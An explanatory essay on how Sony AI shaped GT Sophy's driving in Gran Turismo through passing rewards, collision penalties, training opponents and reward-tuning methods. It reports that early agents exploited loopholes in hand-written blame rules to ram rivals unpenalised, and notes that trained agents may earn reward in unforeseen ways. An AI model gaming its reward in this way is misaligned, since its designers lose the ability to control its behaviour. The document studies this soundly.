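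The penalty for losing ground also gives the agent a reason to defend its position. Under the progress reward alone, a car that a faster rival passes cleanly loses no reward, because its own speed has not changed. Suppose the agent is 5 metres ahead and the rival gains 0.2 metres a step until it is 40 metres in front. At a weight of 0.5, the penalty totals 8.7 after discounting. The agent would therefore give up as much as 8.7 metres of discounted progress to keep the rival behind, for example by taking a slower line that blocks the inside of a corner. Wurman and colleagues list defensive play as the other purpose of the penalty.

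A crash also loses the agent more reward if the race continues afterwards, because nearby cars drive away while it is stationary. In the version of the example with a five-second stop and no collision penalty, a passing reward that counted only gains would raise the threshold from 8.9% to about 12%. Counting the ground lost during the stop lowers this to about 11%. The symmetric reward is therefore slightly less effective against timidity than a one-sided one, but the difference is small and worth accepting to remove the reward loops.

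An agent with a symmetric reward can still prefer an early, temporary pass to a later, permanent one. Suppose it gets 10 for passing and −10 for being passed, and can either pass now and lose the place again ten seconds later, or wait ten seconds and pass for good. After discounting, the temporary pass is worth 6.5 and the permanent one 3.5, because the first ten seconds carry about two-thirds of the total weight. GT Sophy's tendency to pass at the first opportunity is consistent with this arithmetic, although its training opponents may also have contributed.

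## Case report: how GT Sophy's developers corrected timid driving

The calculations so far give every collision the same fixed penalty. In an organised race, human judges called stewards consider the context of each contact when deciding which driver to penalise. They accept a little unintentional contact, but a driver they penalise must slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. An agent can therefore lose by giving way or by barging through, and GT Sophy's developers produced both kinds of agent within a few months.

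The developers worked fast. According to Sony AI, its training system came online in January 2021, and the first public race took place on 2 July. Training one policy to drive in traffic took 7 to 12 days on 21 PlayStations. In GamesRadar's *Sony AI's first major product is a fast-learning Gran Turismo racer*, project leader Peter Wurman says everyone had underestimated how hard it would be to keep the agent from being too aggressive or too timid.

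### From giving way to ramming

The early agents received a penalty for every collision. In their first tests against some of the best players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo, they sometimes braked needlessly or gave way. Sony AI's developers feared that opponents would learn to exploit this. A rival who knows that the car ahead will yield can take its position by driving towards it.

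The developers attributed the timid driving partly to penalizing the agent for collisions that opponents caused, which it can reliably prevent only by staying away from other cars. The agent with very large penalties went as far as pulling off the road until everyone had gone. Nature's *Peer Review File*, which contains the developers' replies to the paper's referees, describes a milder effect. If the penalty is too strong, the agent becomes too timid to pass and gives up its driving line to get out of opponents' way.

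The developers next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The game reports contact but doesn't identify who was at fault, so they needed a way to assign blame. They considered training a classifier, a program that would learn from labelled examples which car was at fault, but had too few labelled collisions. They then wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and conversations with stewards. They tried several versions, and every time the agent found a way to hit an opponent without being penalised. Wurman and colleagues report that stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

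A fault rule that always blamed the car behind would leave a loophole, because the agent could swerve in front of a rival and brake without being penalised for the collision. A passing reward gives the agent a reason to exploit such loopholes, since a rival that spins or slows down loses ground. At GT Sophy's weight of 0.5, leaving a rival 20 metres behind after starting level earns a reward of up to 10.

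Just over a week before the July race, the agents met Polyphony Digital's players again. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The feedback was that such agents would be thrown out of the real event. Sony AI attributes the ramming to loopholes in the reward function. The penalty for losing ground, which is meant to encourage defence, could help explain the blocking, though Sony AI does not make that connection. Training runs took 7 to 12 days, so the developers had time for about one more.

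### Three penalties added together

The main change in that last week was a reward function with a small penalty for any contact and further penalties for contact that stewards would probably punish. Wurman and colleagues define three terms, in which cᵢ is 1 if the agent is in contact with opponent i and 0 otherwise.

- Any-collision penalty: −maxᵢ cᵢ. The agent receives −1 whenever it touches another car, whoever caused the contact and however many cars it touches. The purpose is to discourage collisions in general and pushing cars off the road.
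- Rear-end penalty: −Σᵢ cᵢ · aᵢ · ‖v − vᵢ‖². Here aᵢ is 1 if the opponent is ahead of the agent and 0 otherwise, and v and vᵢ are the velocities of the two cars. Doubling the difference in speed quadruples the penalty. Hitting a car from behind often makes it lose control, and it was a common reason for stewards to penalise the agent.
- Unsporting-collision penalty: −maxᵢ uᵢ, used only on the Circuit de la Sarthe. On a straight, uᵢ is 1 if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes the opponent. In a curve, it is 1 for any collision except one in which the opponent runs into the back of the agent.

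The reward function multiplies each term by a weight. *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022), a study that reuses GT Sophy's reward function, lists weights for Sarthe of 4 for any collision, 0.1 for rear-ending and 5 for unsporting collisions. A metre of progress earns a reward of 1, and a metre gained on a nearby rival earns 0.5. The table shows the penalty for one step of contact at these weights, assuming that the rear-end formula uses metres per second.

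| Contact on Sarthe | Any collision | Rear-end | Unsporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival runs into the back of the agent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The cars touch side by side in a curve at equal speed | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| The agent hits the car ahead at 2 m/s more | 4 | 0.4 | 5 | 9.4 |
| The agent hits the car ahead at 10 m/s more | 4 | 10 | 5 | 19 |
| The agent hits the car ahead at 20 m/s more | 4 | 40 | 5 | 49 |

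Sony AI calls the any-collision penalty small, and it is small compared with the progress reward. At 300 km/h the car covers 8.3 metres per step, so a one-step touch cancels about half the progress reward for that step. But the penalty is not small compared with the unsporting penalty, since it makes up nearly half the total penalty for a sideswipe. Longer contact is penalised more, because the penalty applies at every step while the game reports a collision.

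The worked example helps explain why this combination avoided both faults. With a passing reward, a successful pass was worth 26.8 more than following. Even if every pass involved brushing the rival for one step, without losing speed, a penalty of 4 for the touch would leave passing 22.8 ahead, so the agent should still pass. If the penalty were 500, the agent should pass only when the chance of touching is below 5.4%.

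A penalty of 4 is still enough to make a clean pass score higher than one with contact, provided the agent can do both. Under a fault rule with a loophole, both passes could earn the same reward. A shove that counts as unsporting and lasts three steps incurs a penalty of 27, slightly more than the agent gains from the pass.

The any-collision penalty depends only on contact, so the agent still loses 4 if it finds a gap in the other two rules, for example by causing a collision that looks like another driver's fault. Because those two rules penalize the worst driving, the developers did not have to raise the any-collision penalty to the level that had made the agent timid on Sarthe.

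The selective penalties still do not match blame exactly. In a curve, the agent receives the unsporting penalty even if the opponent steers into it. It is also penalized for running into a rival who brakes unexpectedly early, but stewards would penalize it for that too. Wurman and colleagues point out that a human may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and that the following car receives the penalty if it fails to allow for this.

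### Seeing other cars and practising around them

A driver who cannot tell what the next car is doing has to leave more room. Sony AI's developers tried three ways of describing opponents to the network before they were satisfied.

The first imitated lidar, the laser ranging system on many self-driving cars. Up to two dozen virtual rays extended from the agent's car, and each returned the distance to the nearest opponent it hit. A car between two rays went undetected, and distance alone did not show whether an opponent was speeding up or slowing down. The second divided the area around the agent into cells and gave the position, velocity and steering angle of the car in each cell. If two cars shared a cell, the agent received data only on the nearer one, and its response could change abruptly when a car crossed between cells.

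The final version used two lists, one for cars ahead and one for cars behind, each with room for seven opponents. The lists covered 60 metres in front of the agent, or 75 on Sarthe, and 20 metres behind. Sony AI says that these lists, along with larger networks, better algorithms and more varied practice, allowed GT Sophy to drive safely closer to other cars. In the break-even calculation, these changes lowered the actual chance of a crash.

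The agent needed specially arranged practice because some opportunities to pass are rare. In a slingshot pass, a car follows its rival closely on a long straight, gains speed in the reduced air resistance behind it (the slipstream), and then pulls out. The conditions for this may arise only a few times in a race, or not at all. If the training opponents always keep to the right, the agent also learns to pass only on the left. Wurman and colleagues therefore built exercises in which simple controllers kept opponents on chosen lines.

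*Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* illustrates how much the choice of training data can matter when the reward stays the same. Its agents practised slingshot passes on a 1,700-metre section of Sarthe. Five runs with ordinary sampling of past experience took from 70 to 505 epochs (of 6,000 training updates each) to start winning. Another five runs replayed slipstreaming and winning episodes more often, and all of them won consistently by epoch 110. All ten runs had the same passing reward, so the reward alone did not determine how soon an agent learned to pass.

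### July 2021: timid despite the new penalties

The human team won the first event by 86 points to 70. GT Sophy took first place at Dragon Trail Seaside and Lago Maggiore and led 40 to 38 going into Sarthe, where points counted double, but the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh in that race. The week of changes had made GT Sophy's cars acceptable to the stewards. Over the whole event, they incurred two collision infractions and one warning, compared with one collision infraction for the humans.

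The GT Sophy cars were still timid. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) analyses two incidents at Sarthe. In one, a GT Sophy car in third place stayed about a second behind the car ahead and did not close the gap until the last lap, although it had qualified nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the humans. In the other, a GT Sophy car spun off and, now driving alone, set the fastest lap of the night. The developers suspected that the mere presence of other cars was slowing the agent down. They built a test with an opponent about 60 metres ahead, and the agent again drove slower than it should have.

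According to the training records, the agent drove timidly because it had rarely met opponents between 30 and 75 metres ahead and relied too much on an input that indicated whether any car was within 75 metres. It made too little use of the more detailed information about that car's distance and speed.

The reward function does not easily explain this hesitation. Even if the agent were 2 m/s faster, it would need 30 seconds to reach a car 60 metres ahead, which is beyond its time scale of about ten seconds. Slowing down reduced its progress without protecting it from anything. A lower collision penalty or a higher passing reward would not obviously have corrected the mistake, and the passing reward did not apply to a rival more than 40 metres ahead.

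The other incident came on the last lap. A GT Sophy car caught Tomoaki Yamanaka, one of the human champions, and passed him with a slingshot manoeuvre. Yamanaka then used the slipstream to attack, and the logs show that GT Sophy braked and let him through. The developers found some of the same problems with inputs and training data. They also found that the cars GT Sophy had trained against could not catch up once they were behind, so it had little experience of being passed.

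One of the paper's referees, the Stanford engineer J. Christian Gerdes, noticed a different weakness in the July race at Seaside. Three GT Sophy cars ended up close together and fell back from the others until one broke free. In Nature's review file, Gerdes attributes this to a passing reward with too short a time horizon. In his view, an experienced driver would not fight for seventh place, because passing and defending slow both cars. The driver would instead follow, catch the main group and prepare a pass at a corner where the car ahead was slow.

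The developers answered that a single race was not statistically significant and that their own analysis had found that the agent was timid around other cars. Both diagnoses may be right, since an agent could waste time fighting its own copies and still brake when a strong human driver attacked.

### October 2021: winning the rematch

The developers had 111 days before the rematch. The July agents had used one policy for driving alone and another for traffic, and the spin at Sarthe happened when a car switched between them in mid-corner. A single, deeper network replaced both. Sony AI also lists these changes:

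- The developers removed the input that merely signalled a car somewhere ahead or behind.
- They added exercises in catching opponents 30 to 70 metres ahead and reduced the share of solo driving.
- They trained stronger opponents that were also well behaved.
- They tested candidate policies for slowing down behind distant cars and for braking when another car tried to pass.

Wurman and colleagues also mention small changes to the rewards and describe how the developers selected a policy. Training produced thousands of saved policies whose skills rose and fell from one version to the next. The developers filtered them by lap time and collisions, tested the rest on particular skills and raced the best against each other. Polyphony Digital's test drivers then tried the finalists.

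GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October by 104 points to 52. It finished first, second, fourth and fifth at both Seaside and Maggiore, and first, second, fifth and sixth at Sarthe. On the fourth lap at Sarthe, one of its cars passed Yamanaka for the lead at almost the same place where he had passed in July. The cars came nearly wheel to wheel, but this time GT Sophy did not yield.

Sarthe had the most incidents. GT Sophy received two penalties there for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Both sides also received several smaller penalties for leaving the track, particularly in the final chicane. GT Sophy therefore received about as many collision penalties as in July, although it drove more boldly. Three races in each event are too few to tell whether the extra boldness increased the risk of a penalty.

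### Faults that remained

Corner cutting in Sarthe's chicanes, which are quick sequences of tight turns, is the only remaining problem that Wurman and colleagues directly connect to the passing reward. They switched that reward off in the first and final chicanes and doubled the penalty for leaving the track there.

These measures did not entirely work. In their replies to the referees, the developers say the agent still made ill-advised attempts to pass in the final chicane and was penalized, when it could have passed later. The passing reward is also not the only reason to cut corners, since Sony AI's agent without an off-track penalty did so to lap faster.

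According to Wurman and colleagues, one weakness in GT Sophy's strategy is that it passes at the first opportunity on a straight, even when its opponent could pass back. They do not attribute this habit to the passing reward, although the habit is consistent with that reward and Gerdes's criticism also supports a link.

The developers' replies in Nature's review file suggest other explanations for a similar fault, a doomed attempt to pass on the outside at the end of a straight. The July agent had trained against drivers slightly worse than the human champions, so it may have learned that such a pass would succeed. The races also had no tyre wear or fuel consumption, so a failed attempt might have had almost no downside. If so, trying was reasonable even with a small chance of success.

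The same doubt applies to GT Sophy's habit of attacking a car that was about to serve a penalty. A passing reward encourages the agent to gain ground immediately, but the agent may also not have known that the other car would soon have to slow down. The inputs that Wurman and colleagues list for each opponent don't include pending penalties. Without that information, the agent could not have learned to wait for these cars in particular, whatever its reward.

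The start at Sarthe needed a separate policy. The cars began from a standstill shortly before the first chicane, and all eight reached it together. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through fairly smoothly, but against humans there was always a lot of bumping. The developers tried many variations of the reward function to find a starting policy that the test drivers would accept and that did not lose too many places. In October, GT Sophy used this policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

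Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place before recovering to win. The developers do not attribute the difficulty to the passing reward. In a friendly rematch right afterwards, GT Sophy used the cautious starting policy for the whole race, with similar results, so the bolder policy may have made little difference after the first chicane.

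### Separating the causes

The developers made some changes together, so this history doesn't show the effect of each one. It does show that an agent can be penalized for every collision and still race boldly. It also shows that changing the collision penalties was not enough, since the July agents already had the combined penalties and still braked for Yamanaka.

The agent that pulled off the road is the closest this sequence comes to an experiment on penalties, because the developers trained it specifically to demonstrate the effect of large ones. It shows what happens at an extreme, but not how large a penalty must be before avoidance begins. The developers based their diagnosis of the July hesitation on more than watching the race, since they reproduced the fault in a test and found a gap in the training data that could explain it. Because they then changed the inputs, the exercises and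 the opponents together, the improvement in October is consistent with their diagnosis but does not confirm each part of it.

The developers also discarded policies that braked when another car tried to pass, so some of the improvement may have come from choosing better among the trained policies.

The scores reflect more than willingness to overtake. The October policy was significantly faster in traffic than its predecessor, and Gerdes observed that a much faster car can win without much skill at passing. The October policies consistently beat the July ones in the developers' own tests, which shows that the agent had improved overall. Better evidence on overtaking comes from 100 races between two similar GT Sophy policies at Sarthe. The cars passed each other on many parts of the track, most often by using the slipstream on the straights.

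It is unclear from the published accounts whether the agents that gave way in the first tests already had the passing reward, so their driving cannot be compared before and after it was added.

### GT Sophy since the races

GT Sophy first appeared in Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023 and became a permanent feature that November, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. Version 2.1, released in March 2025, let players choose it for individual rival cars in custom races, according to the official Gran Turismo announcement. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid expansion.

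The developers continued to adjust how boldly GT Sophy drives. GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption* quotes Patrick MacAlpine of Sony AI as saying they updated the reward functions to allow control of aggression and overtaking. The baseline reward function in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* still has the penalty for any contact, alongside a more complex one intended to determine fault. Muslimani and colleagues use a simpler version in Gran Turismo 7. Its single collision penalty grows with the square of the difference in speed, so a gentle touch incurs almost no penalty.

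## Controlled experiments: removing or changing one part of the training

GT Sophy's developers ran ablations that can at least partly separate the effects of the changes to its training, which the 2021 races could not do. In each ablation, they removed or changed a component of the training, trained new agents from scratch and compared them with agents that had received the full training (the baseline).

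Wurman and colleagues scored the agents in team races, with four copies of the agent under test against four copies of a finished GT Sophy policy. The eight finishing positions earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, a total of 39 per race, so 19.5 is a tie. If one team takes the first four places, it scores 29 and the other team scores 10.

### Removing the passing reward

One set of comparisons covered the passing reward and several parts of the practice programme. The developers used copies of a slightly weaker GT Sophy as opponents to make the importance of each component clearer.

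| Training | Average team score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.73 | |
| No simple controllers to keep opponents on chosen lines | 19.41 | −0.32 |
| No slipstream exercises | 18.57 | −1.16 |
| No slipstream exercises, and one table of past experience instead of several | 16.73 | −3.00 |
| No passing reward | 14.88 | −4.85 |

Removing the passing reward hurt performance the most. The baseline team roughly tied with its opponents, while the team without the reward lost about 24 points to 15. Finishing third, fifth, sixth and seventh in every race would give almost the same score, which is halfway between the baseline and the lowest possible score.

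The tables in the fourth row hold the recorded driving from which the agent learns. GT Sophy had 8 to 10 of them, and every training batch took a fixed share from each. With a single table, random sampling could leave out an exercise for a while, and the agent could lose a skill it had already learned.

The result for the passing reward agrees with the break-even calculation for equally fast rivals. The opponents in this test were about as good as the baseline agent, which is when a passing reward should matter most. Against slower cars, the progress reward already gives the agent a reason to pass, so removing the passing reward would probably lead to a smaller loss. In Nature's review file, Gerdes notes that GT Sophy was much faster than the humans on two of the three tracks. The 4.85 points are therefore a poor guide to how much the passing reward contributed to the October victory.

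The team score also does not show how the agent lost places. It may have stayed behind rivals it could have passed, or let rivals through, since removing the passing reward also removes the penalty for losing ground. Wurman and colleagues do not report the number of passes or collisions for this comparison. The experiment is good evidence that the passing reward makes a team more competitive, but it does not measure how much more contact the reward causes.

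Another referee objected that the first version of the paper averaged only three training runs, and suggested 8 to 16. Each run starts from a different random seed, which affects what the agent learns. The developers raised the number to five and added the range of results, but conceded that each run required too many resources for them to reach the statistical confidence they wanted.

Five runs with the reward and five without can be enough to detect a large effect. If the reward made no difference, the chance that all five agents without it would score below all five agents with it is 1 in 252. Small differences, such as the 0.32 points in the second row, could easily be noise.

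Skills also varied within a single training run. Wurman and colleagues repeatedly tested agents on one slipstream pass between epochs 1,000 and 2,000 of training. Even the baseline's success rate rose and fell, though the full set of exercises made the skill more robust. The passing reward did not change during this time. The same run can therefore produce an agent that passes well and, a little earlier or later, one that fails to pass.

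The developers also tested the other parts of the reward on an empty track, Lago Maggiore. When they replaced the progress reward with a fixed penalty for every step, which is the most direct way to reward a short lap time, the agent never learned to complete the track. When they instead removed the penalty for leaving the track, the average lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%. A penalty can therefore make an agent faster as well as more careful, at least when the penalized behavior also slows the agent down.

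### Removing the collision penalties

Another ablation tested the small penalty for any contact, which the developers had added to close loopholes in their more selective penalties. Some agents trained without that penalty but kept the ones for rear-ending and unsporting contact, while others trained with no collision penalties. Each result is an average over ten seven-lap races on the Circuit de la Sarthe against copies of the October GT Sophy.

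The agents became notably more aggressive as the developers removed penalties. Wurman and colleagues plot the team score against the number of "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that stewards might punish. The collision scale runs to 120 for this experiment, but only to 50 on a similar chart for the experiment on training opponents.

The agents that lacked only the any-collision penalty are the most informative. They still lost reward for running into the car ahead or sideswiping it on a straight, yet they drove more aggressively than the baseline. This supports the developers' view that the selective penalties were not enough by themselves.

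Earlier agents had found ways around the developers' hand-written rules for assigning blame, so a count of questionable collisions based on similar rules could miss the same kinds of contact. The count could also resemble the penalties so closely that removing a penalty would raise it almost automatically. In Nature's review file, the developers call their measures of sportsmanship proxies that point in the right direction, and say the criteria remain subjective.

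The test drivers and stewards also found the agents trained without the full set of penalties much too unsportsmanlike, so the rise in aggression was not just a product of the counting method.

This experiment only lowered the penalties, so it does not measure how much more timid a larger penalty for any collision makes the agent. The developers give no scores for that effect.

### Changing the training opponents

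A third experiment left the reward alone and changed the cars that the agent practised against. Sony AI trained five agents from scratch with each of three groups of opponents:

- The baseline group mixed the game's built-in drivers with well-behaved agents from earlier training runs.
- The aggressive group consisted of earlier agents that were prone to cause accidents.
- The built-in group contained only the game's own drivers.

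All 15 agents then raced in teams against the October GT Sophy at Sarthe. The developers had picked the best policy by hand for the races against humans, but here they used the final policy from each run. This makes the comparison fairer, because hand-picking could hide a difference between the training methods.

The baseline agents did best on both team score and questionable collisions. The agents trained against aggressive cars were not very competitive because, according to Sony AI, they had learned to avoid other cars. The agents trained only against built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions.

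The break-even calculation shows how the same reward can produce a bold agent or a timid one. In the worked example with a passing weight of 0.5 and a crash penalty of 500, an attempt is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is below 2.7%. If attempts to pass careful drivers end in a crash 1% of the time, and attempts to pass reckless drivers 5% of the time, the agent should pass the careful drivers and stay behind the reckless ones. An agent that has met only reckless drivers cannot have learned that careful drivers are safer to pass, so it is likely to stay behind them too.

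This fault appears only when the agent meets drivers who behave differently from its training opponents. Inspecting the reward function would not reveal it, and neither would testing the agent against those opponents, since avoiding them may be the best policy.

The low scores could have other causes. An agent that reckless drivers keep knocking off the track gets less practice at driving side by side, so it may be less skilled as well as more wary. The groups may also have differed in speed and variety as well as aggression. Sony AI writes only that the agents "seemed to develop" a kind of learned helplessness. A direct test of caution would measure how much room the agents leave other cars, or how often they brake when they could safely pass.

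The two published accounts also explain the third group's collisions differently. Wurman and colleagues write that agents trained only against built-in drivers became too aggressive. Sony AI's later article says that these opponents did not vary enough for the agents to learn to handle other kinds of driver. If the second explanation is right, the agents could have collided more without being more willing to take risks. An agent that expects every car to behave like a built-in driver will misjudge a rival who defends or takes an unusual line, and may hit that rival while attempting what looks like a safe pass.

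The choice of test opponent probably favoured the baseline agents. They had practised against other trained agents, and the October GT Sophy had trained with the baseline mixture of opponents, so they were likely to find its driving more familiar than the built-in group did. The developers had rejected training an agent only against copies of itself because this left it unprepared for human imprecision. Tests against copies of GT Sophy have the same weakness, since they use one skilled and fairly predictable opponent, and the training methods might rank differently against people.

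### Driving first, passing second, caution last

Song and colleagues had studied the order of training in Gran Turismo before GT Sophy's races. Their car drove an Audi TT on the Tokyo Expressway track and sensed its surroundings with 72 simulated laser beams that reached 20 metres. They trained it in three stages:

1. The car drove without opponents, with a reward for progress and a penalty for hitting walls, until it was very fast.
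2. Song and colleagues added a built-in driver 200 metres ahead, along with the reward for gaining ground and a penalty for hitting other cars.
3. They increased the collision penalties and continued the training.

The agent was trained to drive before it was trained to overtake because an untrained agent completes too few passes to learn from. Song and colleagues warn that the critic's estimates for unfamiliar situations such as overtaking can be badly wrong.

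When training moved from the first stage to the second, Song and colleagues kept the recorded solo driving and gradually replaced it with new driving with an opponent. They also reset the part of the network that controls how much the car varies its actions. Without this reset, a car that had learned one fast way around an empty track might have tried too few alternatives to discover how to pass.

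The paper does not explain in detail why the stronger penalties came last, but this order reduces the risk that the car learns to stay behind while it is still bad at passing. By the third stage, the car could already pass, so it could respond to the stronger penalty by passing more cleanly.

Song and colleagues compared three agents to test the stages. The weights in the table multiply the square of the car's own speed whenever that car touches a wall or another car.

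| Agent | Stages | Collision weight in stage 2 | Collision weight in stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Two | 0.005 | |
| Agent 2 | Three | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Agent 3 | Three | 0.005 | 0.01 |

This is a sensible design because comparing the first two agents shows the effect of adding a third stage while the penalty stays the same, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of doubling the penalty.

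Each agent started behind five built-in drivers, either 50 or 200 metres back, and ran each test ten times. An expert human player ran each test twice, and the better result was the benchmark. Song and colleagues measured travel time, distance, and the time spent in contact with cars and walls.

All three agents and the human overtook all five cars. Starting from 50 metres back, the agents performed about as well overall as the human. In its fastest run from that distance, Agent 3 passed the five cars faster than the human did but had more collisions with both cars and walls. It took the outside line at high speed through a sharp turn where the human went inside and had to slow down considerably.

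Doubling the penalty therefore did not make the agent timid, but the agent still drove less cleanly than the human. Song and colleagues chart the travel and collision times of the three agents, but they do not state in their written conclusions how much of the difference came from the penalty.

The stronger penalty was still fairly small. If the formula uses metres per second, the penalty for one step of contact at 55 m/s (198 km/h) is 15 with the lower weight and 30 with the higher one. The car receives 5.5 per step for progress at that speed, so even the higher penalty cancels only the reward for about half a second of driving. Longer contact adds a penalty at each step.

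The opponents were also slow. The built-in driver needed 86.9 seconds for a lap, while a solo agent trained with the same algorithm needed 80.1. On average, the agent was about 7% faster. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, an agent with that advantage, rewarded only for progress and with no crash penalty, should accept a crash risk of up to about 7%. It might have learned to pass without any reward for gaining ground, but Song and colleagues did not train such an agent.

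The ten repetitions make each agent's result more reliable, but all ten are drives by the same trained network, so they do not show whether a second training run with the same settings would produce a similar driver. In its 2026 retrospective, Sony AI says the project demonstrated "rudimentary passing skills", which seems fair given the opponents.

### Racing from camera images

In 2025, Lee and colleagues used a similar reward for an agent that drives in Gran Turismo 7 using a small camera image and readings of the car's own motion. They kept the progress reward, the symmetric reward for gaining ground, a fixed penalty for any contact, and a further penalty that grows with the square of the difference in speed.

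The contact penalty was smaller relative to the reward for gaining ground than in GT Sophy, at least for light contact. The agent received a reward of 3 for a metre gained on a nearby rival and a penalty of 6 for one step of contact, so one step of contact cancelled two metres of gain. With GT Sophy's weights of 0.5 and 4 at Sarthe, it cancelled eight metres.

During training, the agent raced against between 0 and 19 built-in drivers, whose cars varied in weight and engine power by up to 25% either way. Practising only in a full field could have made basic driving harder to learn. In the tests, the agent started last of 20 cars and raced for four laps. Lee and colleagues compared it with a human expert, a former world champion and a new agent that used GT Sophy's architecture.

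The camera agent consistently finished first on all three tracks. On the Tokyo Expressway, it won by a larger margin than any of the others, perhaps because it could see which way other cars were facing, while the GT Sophy agent received each car as a single point. At Spa-Francorchamps, it matched the GT Sophy agent and beat both humans. At Sarthe, it beat the expert and most of the champion's results, but spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did. Most of those collisions happened at the first corner.

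In Tokyo, the camera agent was compared with an agent that had trained only against built-in drivers, without the mixture of opponents that prepared the original GT Sophy for human champions. Sony AI's retrospective is therefore not quite right that the camera agent beat "the original GT Sophy" there.

Training only against built-in drivers worked well for both programs here, although it had produced many collisions in GT Sophy's experiment. This is probably because the test opponents this time were also built-in drivers. The camera agent overtook these drivers very well, but it did not race directly against people or other trained agents.

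Lee and colleagues trained with three seeds and ran 500 test races for each selected policy. The 500 races measure each policy precisely, but the method can be judged from only three training runs. From each run, they selected the policy with the largest winning margin whose collision time was below the champion's worst. The results therefore show what the method can achieve with its best policies selected, and a typical policy from the same training may be worse. Selecting on a noisy measure could also help explain the result at Sarthe, since a policy that passes the collision limit partly by luck will tend to do worse in later races.

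They did not remove the passing reward, so their success does not show that the agent needed it. However, two of their ablations, both run in Tokyo with the reward unchanged, are relevant to passing.

One experiment removed the agent's memory, the part of the network that carries information from one image to the next. The agent then overtook no cars. A single image does not show how fast a rival is moving, and a car beside the agent may be out of view. The memory also helps the agent keep track of the circuit, so without it the agent may have driven too poorly to get into a position to pass. Either way, a generous reward for gaining ground was not enough to make the agent overtake.

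The other experiment changed only the critic's inputs. The critic normally receives exact data on the track and nearby cars, which the driving network never receives. When the critic had only the camera images and the car's own readings, the agent failed to win most of its test races. The critic is not used during races, so the worse results must have come from its poorer estimates during training.

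## Controlled experiments: choosing how bold the agent should be

Removing a reward shows whether it matters, but a designer also has to decide how large it should be. The break-even calculation gives the crash risk below which an agent with given reward weights will attempt a pass. It doesn't determine what risk is acceptable, which may depend on whether the player wants a clean race or a hard opponent.

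Designers usually find the reward weights by trial and error. They choose some values, train an agent, watch it drive, and then adjust the values. For GT Sophy, each attempt took more than a week. Two projects at Sony AI tried to shorten this process. One learns the weights from people's rankings of recorded drives, and the other trains a single policy for a range of settings, so a user can choose a setting after training.

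### Scoring a reward function without training an agent

A reward function implicitly ranks recorded drives, because anyone can add up the reward each drive would have earned. People can rank the same drives by watching them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well the two rankings agree with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC):

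TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. Without ties, the formula is (P − Q) / (P + Q). A score of 1 means that the two agree on every pair, −1 means that they disagree on every pair, and 0 means that they agree on half the pairs.

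In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0, and a crash −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so this reward function ranks that driver above the parked car. Driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when the crash probability is 10/60, or about 17%. Someone who would rather leave the car parked than crash one time in ten disagrees with the reward function on this pair, which lowers the score.

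The score takes moments to compute, so a designer can try many weights before training anything. Muslimani and colleagues tested its usefulness in 2026 with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, who tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game of landing a spacecraft between two flags. Six saw the score after every change, while the other five saw only the returns of the recorded landings.

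Agents trained with the first group's final weights reached the landing pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the second group. The difference is statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. In the second group, one participant's agents almost always succeeded and the other four participants' agents never did. Participants who had the score changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, so tuning was not quick even with the score.

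A high score also does not guarantee a good agent. The game's standard reward function scored only 0.62 against the expert's preferences in this study, yet agents trained with it always landed on the pad. Weights that the researchers later learned from those preferences scored between 0.81 and 0.88, but agents trained with them succeeded 70% of the time. The score covers only the recorded behaviour, and a trained agent may find ways to earn reward that the recordings don't show.

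### Learning the weights from rankings

People made dozens of adjustments even with the score, so Muslimani and colleagues had a program adjust the weights instead. TAC itself is awkward for this purpose because it only counts pairs. A small change in a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the score does not change and gives the program no direction to follow. Their differentiable version, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with a smooth curve:

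Soft-TAC = average of y · tanh[α(G₁ − G₂)]

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two drives, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the person prefers the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steeply. With α = 1, as in the experiments, a pair contributes 0.46 if the preferred drive's return is 0.5 higher, and 0.995 if it is 3 higher. The program repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the average contribution.

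The usual alternative, cross-entropy, uses the difference in return to estimate how likely a person is to prefer one drive over another, and penalises confident errors heavily. Pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly have little effect under Soft-TAC, because its curve is nearly flat there. In a toy problem with four correct judgements and one incorrect one, the error kept cancelling the progress made under cross-entropy, while the weight learned with Soft-TAC grew steadily.

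This makes Soft-TAC robust to mistakes in the human rankings. However, it would also ignore judgements that conflict with the reward function because they depend on something the function does not measure, such as whether a move was fair.

### Aggressive and timid agents in Gran Turismo 7

For the test in Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues recorded 79 three-lap races on the Circuit de la Sarthe, using 19 different cars. Domain experts watched videos of the races in small sets, each with a single car, and ranked the races in each set from most aggressive to most timid without seeing any statistics. Ranking five races gives ten pairs and ranking three gives three, for a total of 118 pairs across all the sets.

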